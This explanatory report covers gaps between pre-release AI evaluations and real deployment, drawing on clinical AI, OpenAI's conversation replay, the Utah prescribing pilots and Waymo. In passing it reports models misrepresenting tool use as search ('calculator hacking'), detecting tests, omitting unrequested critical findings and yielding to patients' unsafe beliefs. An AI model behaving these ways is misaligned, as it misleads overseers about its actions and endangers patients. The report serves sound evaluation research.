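A grader that checks only the requested task will miss dangers that nobody asked about. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models given a narrow task fail to mention such dangers. People do this too. In an earlier experiment that Shin describes, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it.

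Shin combined each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight other critical findings, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart, to make 64 written cases. Four models received each case with three different instructions. The open instruction was to report all significant findings, the focused one was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one was to report only the nodule. The table shows how often each model mentioned the other finding.

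| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The strict result is unsurprising, because the models followed the instruction. The focused result is more worrying, because a doctor could easily ask for a work-up of a nodule without meaning to exclude a collapsed lung. The models were able to report the finding, since they did so when the instruction was open.

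Shin tried three more capable models on 24 of the cases. Under the narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the other finding in 83% to 96% of cases, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, though only nine of its cases under these instructions were usable because it gave so many empty answers. The gap also appeared with images. When asked to count the ribs in chest images, GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star that Shin had pasted on, but it nearly always mentioned the star when asked to describe everything.

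A second model can catch these omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original case and GPT-4o mini's report on the nodule, and asked it to look for anything critical missing from the report. GPT-4o mini had not reported the other finding in any of the 24 cases, and Claude flagged it in all of them. With so few cases, however, Claude could still miss up to 12% of such findings. It also raised three false alerts in 24 cases that had no such finding. At that rate, a hospital producing 1,000 reports a day would get about 125 false alerts.

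The experiment shows that the gap exists, but not how often it would occur in a hospital. Shin made the written cases from templates and used no images of naturally occurring disease in the main tests. Two of the first four models also judged the answers, although the judges agreed closely and Shin checked some of their decisions. A team can test its own system the same way by adding an unrelated danger to some scenarios and running them with both the normal instruction and an open one.

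Because the person using the system might also notice the danger, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that evaluators should test people and AI together. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, both will miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3) if their misses are independent. But if the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the pair will still miss 20%. Their misses could well coincide when a doctor is thinking only about the nodule and asks the AI only about that.

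### Replaying real conversations

Scenarios contain only the situations that someone thought to include. A company that already runs a service can also test a new model on its users' past requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of past conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts each kind of misbehaviour in these replies, which gives a forecast of how often it will happen after release. The company later applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

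OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, and reconstructed forecasts for earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison covered only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods forecast.

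Replay had more difficulty beating the simple guess that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no more accurate overall. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, but a company can't know beforehand which those will be.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service.

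Even if the forecast closely matches the rate measured after release, both can still be wrong. If the grader overlooks half of all harmful replies both before and after release, both rates will be too low. OpenAI also does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, which weakens the evidence from good behaviour in a test. Replay reduces this problem because it uses real conversations. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

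Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still low enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased agent repeating an old task could delete live files or send real messages. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using records of about 120,000 coding tasks by its employees. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. A hospital that wanted to replay an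 agent's orders would need similar material, starting with a copy of each patient's record from the time of the original request.

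## Why good test results fail to carry over to real use

A system can pass careful tests and still do worse once people depend on it. The gaps that researchers have measured have five main causes: the population differs from the one in the test, the equipment differs, the workflow around the system differs, people give the system poor information or misread its answers, or the test measured the wrong thing. Several of these can affect the same system, and each needs a different fix.

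Most of the well-documented cases come from medicine, where hospital records show what happened to each patient. Choong and colleagues suspect that unrealistic test scenarios cause part of the gap between test results and real use in every sector, because developers often start with simplified data when the real data are too sensitive to share. They add that the most compelling examples are often hard to cite, because practitioners describe them at workshops and never publish them.

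### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to American hospitals, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The alarm used a model that gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

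Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the alarm missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total), of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Doctors had already given most of these 843 patients timely antibiotics. The alarm flagged only 183 septic patients whose treatment was late, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

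Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why his team's results differed from Epic's. Epic built the model from cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Its inputs even included antibiotic orders, a form of leakage. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

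Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh, a member of the Michigan team, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. The Michigan team used both a different hospital and a different definition from Epic's, so its result can't show how much of the drop in performance came from each.

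*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of the alarm at four American health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so location alone made a large difference. At the best site, the old model did as well as Epic had claimed.

### How the share of correct alarms depends on the population

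As with the Bayesian sepsis alarm, a smaller share of alarms are correct where fewer patients are ill, even if the model is just as accurate. Suppose an alarm flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95% of the others (its specificity). If a developer tests it where 10% of patients are ill, about 67% of its alarms will be correct. If a hospital then uses it where 1% are ill, only about 15% will be correct.

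| Among 10,000 patients | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Other patients flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 900 ÷ 1,350 = 67% | 90 ÷ 585 = 15% |

The general formula, where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill, is:

> share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

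Wong, Currey and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm, setting the threshold at each site so that it caught 60% of septic patients. The alarm then stayed silent for 96% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of the Cleveland alarms were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of the Cleveland visits analyzed and 6.4% of the Oregon ones.

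In practice, sensitivity and specificity change with the population too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Among patients with sepsis, the model flagged 35% of those under 34 and 67% of those over 69. Among patients without sepsis, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger group and 32% of the older group. The AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 in the older group, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

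### Epic's second version and the choice of measure

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original.

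The claimed AUC held up in use, but a hospital that relied on it alone would have missed several problems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. In the first hour, the model also can't give a reliable score until the laboratory returns a blood count. At Michigan, the researchers had to leave out 30% of septic visits for this reason, and an alarm that catches 60% of the rest catches only 42% of all septic patients.

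The study could also have made the alarm look better than it was. Doctors saw the alarms and may have responded by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders. The rate of sepsis didn't rise after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests this effect was small.

Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by studying the alarm while it ran silently, but they found another in the usual way of measuring its performance. Most studies give each patient a single result. Tuttle's team first did the same, using a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and any other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This method produced the AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

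A nurse, however, has to judge each alarm when it appears, without knowing whether or when sepsis will begin. The researchers went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alarms to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. The first method had not counted false alarms early in a septic patient's stay. Its results were also better because patients without sepsis had short stays, typically under five hours, which left little time for false alarms.

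The drop may be smaller elsewhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored each prediction against what happened in the following 12 hours. Their hospitals, unlike Tuttle's, had tuned the model, and the two teams also calculated the figure differently. Anyone comparing two sepsis alarms should check that the developers calculated their figures the same way.

The studies also conflict over muting, in which the software suppresses a patient's further alarms for several hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. That result may understate the value of muting, since a nurse who answered the first alarm might watch the patient more closely. A hospital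 would need to test its muting rule with its own staff.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system had a different problem. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage that can cause blindness. The offline test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders caught 74%.

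Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them. Previously, patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their eye photographs. The system could return a result within minutes, but only if it accepted the image. Many clinics could not darken a room properly, and poor lighting spoiled photographs. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. It referred those patients to a specialist at another clinic, which could mean an extra journey for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

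The offline test could not have revealed the rejections, because all 25,326 images were gradable. Measuring the rejection rate would have required including ungradable images.

This was an early deployment, and the system's accuracy at reading images did carry over. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients in the Thai programme from December 2018 to March 2020, partly overlapping with the clinic fieldwork. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system was right about sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases, and it caught 91% of those with the disease, compared with 85% for the specialists. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. A programme deciding whether to expand would want referrals for ungradable images counted separately, because better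 lighting could reduce them.

### When members of the public use the model

In Thailand, trained nurses operated the system. When the users are members of the public, the conversation itself can cause the gap. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, then said what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

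| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using models did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't adopt the right answer when the model suggested it. In the table, the models working alone had the full written description of the illness, while the models people used had only what each person chose to type. This comparison is a fair test of how much a health service can learn about a public chatbot from scores on written cases, which here was very little.

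The study is limited because its participants were reading about an invented illness, and a person in pain might describe real symptoms better or worse. The three models were also well behind the best ones available by late 2026. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on written cases wouldn't prove it.

Bean's team tried having another language model play the patient, which would be cheaper for developers, but the simulated patients failed to predict how real people would do. Simulation can still reveal part of the problem. Harvard Medical School described a test called CRAFT-MD, in which four models that did well on medical exam questions did worse when they had to gather the facts through conversation.

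Simulations can also include difficult patients. *MedPRESS* (2026) tested whether models would give in to patients who kept insisting on an unsafe belief, such as that a worrying symptom could wait. In cases about judging symptoms, models agreed with the unsafe belief in 55.5% of answers and gave in at least once in 91% of conversations, usually by the second turn. GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate of unsafe agreement across all types of case, at 21.9%. Among all models' answers, another 20.3% were ambiguous, mostly because they never clearly rejected the belief. A test that counted only outright agreement would have passed these answers, although a patient could easily take a vague answer as permission.

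### Which test would have caught each gap

Nearly all of these gaps were detectable before the system affected any patient, though seldom by the test the developer had run.

| Cause | Example | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Different population | Sepsis is three times as common at one hospital as at another | Silent running at the new site, with results by age group and the share of correct alarms worked out from the local rate |
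| Different equipment | Clinics with poor lighting and slow connections | A trial with each clinic's own cameras, rooms and network that counts every rejected image |
| Different workflow | A rejected photograph means another journey, or muting hides a later alarm | A rehearsal of a full working day with the real staff, including an internet failure |
| Users who give or take information badly | People leave out symptoms or ignore a correct suggestion | A randomised study in which members of the public use the system |
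| Measures that miss what matters | Billing codes stand in for sepsis, or each patient counts once however many alarms sound | A definition of the illness that doesn't depend on what clinicians did, and a count of alarms as staff receive them |

These silent tests need not take long. Tuttle and colleagues collected more than 1,000 stays by patients with sepsis in eleven weeks. The best time to run them is before anyone relies on the system. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's alarm silently side by side, but their hospitals already depended on the alarms for patient care.

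A language model's performance depends partly on the documents it can consult. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 clinical questions under six conditions. In some conditions the model received no supporting documents, and in others it received carefully chosen ones, contradictory ones, or whatever its own search found. The condition accounted for 38% to 45% of the variation in results, depending on the measure, while the model family accounted for only 8% to 17%. If a hospital tests a model with carefully chosen documents and then connects it to its own disorganized files, that change may affect results more than the choice of model does. Dangerous errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When no documents were supplied, the rate of such errors on the 15 riskiest questions ranged from 53% to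 97%.

### Strong results and the search for field evidence

Test results do sometimes carry over, and in three cases where they did, the developers had worked with data close to that of real use. Google had tested its eye-screening system on images from the same national programme that later used it. Epic's second version had been tuned on each hospital's own patients. OpenAI had based its forecasts of misbehaviour, most of which were fairly close, on its own users' conversations. Three examples can't establish a rule, but they fit the causes in the table.

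Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, far outscored doctors in a recent study. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the study, which appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system runs several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests to order. It worked step by step through 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Korean article *"Better than a doctor"* (Park, 2026) reports that it diagnosed 83% of them correctly. Doctors got 22% right unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a second set of cases, from emergency admissions at American hospitals, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

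This test is much more realistic than an exam because the system had to decide what to ask and which tests were worth ordering. The emergency cases also partly address the objection that a journal publishes cases because they are unusual. Chance doesn't explain the result either, since with 304 cases it could shift the 83% by only about four percentage points in either direction.

The comparison with doctors is less reliable. Park reported the technology site TechCrunch's criticism that the doctors were generalists, whereas a hospital would give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. Comparing the AI with them instead might narrow its lead considerably. The cases were also simulated, so nobody had to get a history from a confused patient or wait for a scanner.

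The system still lacks field evidence. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes". Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Park reported that the study had begun, while EconoTimes described it as planned. No results had appeared by early December. So far, the 83% score is strong evidence that the system can work out a diagnosis from accurate information, but it doesn't show whether patients will do better. Randomised trials of medical AI in use can test that.

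### How good is the evidence for an "evaluation gap"?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that this is a general problem, with an "evaluation gap" between how general-purpose AI performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world. It gives three reasons: many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure, good benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and no set of tests can anticipate every kind of failure.

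The report describes two studies to support the second reason, which matters most here. In the first, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores barely changed. These errors showed up in an experiment, before any deployment, although the report cites them as evidence that some harms appear only after deployment. The result is good evidence that standard benchmarks are too narrow, and it suggests that a better test before release could have caught the problem.

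The second study is weaker support. The report says that models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers "across more than 300,000 real interactions" in a medical setting. It cites *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 6,234 American nurses and doctors to test a healthcare AI. *Polaris 3.0*, by the product's maker, Hippocratic AI, describes the same exercise. The company hired the clinicians, who made 307,038 "test calls", and it counted 1.85 million calls with patients separately. The 300,000 interactions were therefore a very large test by paid professionals. They can show that such a test finds faults that a benchmark misses, but not how the product behaves with real patients.

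Most of the other sources the report cites on this point are frameworks, reviews and proposals for better evaluation. They explain why a gap is likely but don't measure it. Repeating the claim can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the report and describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists, but that consensus adds no new measurements.

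The report's conclusion is still reasonable, and the Oxford study supports it better than either of these two because it compared the same models alone and with people using them. Evidence from live services is also starting to appear. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) draws on more than 115 million live exchanges between patients and an AI, and describes failures that prepared test data had missed, such as those that arise when callers speak indirectly or switch languages partway through a call. This is the developers' own account of their product, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

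## Moving from silent running to unsupervised use

Live use can reveal faults that offline tests miss, but it can also hurt people. Each step of a staged release gives the system a little more freedom and produces a different kind of evidence.

| Stage | Who acts | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff, without seeing the output | Accuracy on live inputs | How staff react to the output |
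| Advice that a human must approve | A human who has seen the output | How often people accept the advice | What would happen without the human |
| Review after the fact | The system, with a later check of every case | Results of the system's own decisions | Rare failures |
| Sampled review | The system, with a later check of some cases | Changes in the rate of common errors | Most individual errors |
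| No routine review | The system | Results at full scale | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

### Silent running

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney (Jethro Kwong and colleagues, *The silent trial*, 2022). The model predicts from ultrasound images whether a blockage is the cause. It made predictions for new patients as they arrived, and the clinicians treating them could not see the results. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than guessing.

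The team found that the new patients differed from the earlier ones in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data. The extra sets mattered because the team had used the first one to find the faults. The useless predictions did not affect any child's treatment.

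Silent running also shows how much work a system would create. At the Boston-area hospitals, it showed that Epic's second sepsis alarm would have produced 24 false alarms for each correct one. But it can't show how staff would respond. Suppose a silent alarm flags a septic patient at 2:00 and the doctor, who can't see the flag, orders antibiotics at 5:00. The alarm appears to save three hours. In real use, the nurse might be busy with another patient or have stopped trusting the alarm after a night of false ones, and the doctor might still wait for a blood test. The alarm could therefore save anywhere from zero to three hours, and false alarms could lead to antibiotics for people who don't need them. Once staff act on the alarm, their treatment also changes the records the alarm uses next.

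### When a human must approve the advice

At the next stage, people see the system's advice and decide whether to act on it. This protects patients only if those people can spot when the advice is wrong, and seeing the advice makes that harder. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

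A high approval rate can mean that the AI's advice is good or that reviewers are copying it. A team can tell which by having reviewers record their own decision on some cases before they see the system's. This takes longer, but it shows how often two humans disagree, which provides a baseline for judging disagreement between a human and the AI. Similarly, if reviewers make fewer corrections over several months, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely.

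### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions to adults without a doctor's appointment. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan within 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of three stages of physician review. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. Becker's Hospital Review described this sample as weekly, and reported that the AI can choose only from a short list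 of treatments applied to the skin.

Under its 2026 agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

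Suppose the physicians find no prescribing errors in the first 100 patients. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, 100,000 prescriptions would include about 600 errors, though the real number could be far lower.

Whether 600 possible errors are acceptable depends on how they would affect patients. A wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation or fail to work, so a pilot of this size is easier to defend than one for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. To show that errors affect no more than one prescription in 10,000, Nolla would need to check about 30,000 prescriptions and find no errors.

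The 95% agreement target is much less strict than requiring a perfect record. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla meets the target, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Many disagreements will be matters of taste, such as which of two suitable creams to try first, so the physicians also need to record how much harm each rejected prescription could have done.

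A physician who reviews cases afterwards, rather than approving them beforehand, may be able to see how the patient responded, provided enough time has passed. A patient who joins in the last week of an eight-week stage will have used the treatment for only a few days when the company counts side effects. Later review also suits only harms that are slow or reversible. A physician can stop an irritating cream the following week, but a later review of a car's decision to pull out cannot prevent a collision with a cyclist.

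In the final stage, each ordinary prescription has a 90% chance of never being reviewed. If the AI issued 5,000 a month and five had a serious error, a 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If the AI issued only 200 a month, the physician would check 20, and a month with no errors in the sample would be compatible with an error rate of 14%. A fixed minimum number of reviews would prevent such small samples. Checking every side effect will find some errors that the sample misses, but only if patients notice and report the side effects.

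### When reviewers miss errors

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, checking 500 patients is equivalent to checking 350 perfectly, and the bound rises from 0.6% to about 0.86%, or 860 errors in 100,000 prescriptions. If they notice half, it rises to 1.2%, or 1,200 errors.

A second physician helps most when the two make different mistakes, but two physicians reading the same questionnaire will both miss anything the patient left out. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, and neither physician can account for a pregnancy the patient didn't mention. According to minutes published by the State of Utah, Dr. Smith, a member of the state's medical licensing board, raised this problem about medical AI in general. Smith said that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients sometimes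 omit their history, intentionally or not.

A team can measure what reviewers miss by adding invented patients whose prescriptions contain known errors. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 errors, that would suggest they notice about 70% of such errors, although the 95% confidence interval would run from 46% to 88%. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are invented, and the errors should include missing information as well as obviously wrong drugs.

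### Results from the prescription-renewal pilot

Utah had already begun a pilot with higher stakes. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), to which the state's licensing division is also a party, sets out three phases. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If there were no errors among the first 1,250 patients, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24%, or 240 errors in 100,000.

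In April, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. This was a good reason to think current patients were safe, but it didn't show whether the AI would be safe in the third phase, when most renewals would go out unreviewed.

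In the state's published results for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommendations.

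Doctronic's AI would miss Nolla's 95% target on the first physician's verdict but meet it on the combined one. Second opinions could only raise the figure, because second physicians didn't check the cases the first had approved. If they had, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, only about 83% of the recommendations would have had approval from both.

The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the state welcomed this caution in a new system. An unnecessary referral wastes time, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner could kill someone, so a single agreement rate that combined both kinds of error would be misleading.

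Some of the other evidence is encouraging. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board. But the physicians in the published results worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physicians could agree with it and with each other and still be wrong.

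The state has begun to address both weaknesses. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The slides list better use of such records among the changes to the pilot and report that an independent evaluation has begun. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had produced no results from renewals issued without prior approval.

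### Why supervised results don't predict unsupervised ones

Human supervision prevents some of the failures that the team wants to count. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimates how many, using more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, almost all with a trained operator behind the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions and minor contacts. Whenever an operator had taken over, Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the software had kept driving, and these simulations produced another 29 contacts. By that estimate, the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%.

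The supervised cars had about three contacts per million miles. In simulation, the rate without operators was about 7.7, or 2.6 times as high. A company that used its supervised record to support a safety claim for driverless cars would have badly understated the risk. Most of the contacts were minor, and the researchers expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. The 62% also depends on how alert the operators were and on the simulator's assumptions about what other drivers would have done. The estimate matters less for Waymo now that it has crash records from driverless cars, but a company without such records still needs to make this kind of estimate.

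Predicting how an AI would prescribe without physician review doesn't require a simulator, because its original drafts stay on record. Suppose physicians correct four of the first 100 drafts and no patient has a serious reaction. That result reflects the work of the AI and the physicians together. To predict how the AI would do alone, the team has to judge what each of the four drafts would have done to the patient if no one had corrected it.

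The patients may change too. People who join a closely watched pilot may tolerate more questions than those who later download a cheap app. Some people will also learn which answers lead to a refusal and try again with different ones. A physician might notice two conflicting questionnaires from the same person, but after the supervised stages nobody will review most questionnaires.

### Military testing with representative users

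Waymo's operators were trained to supervise its cars, but many systems are eventually used by people with much less training than their testers. The US military addresses this through operational testing by typical users. By law, a major weapons programme generally can't move beyond a low initial rate of production until this testing is complete. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in roles they would also have in combat use.

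This last rule matters a great deal for AI. An engineer who helped build an image-recognition tool may know that it confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers at dusk, and will check those cases without thinking, but a tired analyst on a night shift may not. If the engineer operates the tool during the test, the result will reflect knowledge that the analyst doesn't have. The National Academies committee concluded that retrained models need repeated testing, which makes the rule expensive to follow because each round needs representative users as well as data.

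The Pentagon has reduced the staff who oversee these tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

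The armed services run most of the tests, so the cuts didn't end operational testing. The office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. Hegseth's case is reasonable if that work merely duplicated the services' own. But the services usually want the weapons they are testing, and an independent office is most useful when a service is keen to accept a weapon that isn't ready.

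### Stopping rules and repeated looks

A stopping rule states in advance which results will make a team pause, go back a stage or move forward. Without one, a team can easily decide that a disappointing result is good enough. The published Doctronic agreement lists measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians but gives no pass marks. In its *Regulatory Relief Process* guidance, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does expect companies to publish the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it. Outsiders can then see whether Doctronic moved forward with, say, 91% or 97% agreement, but not whether the state would have accepted 85%.

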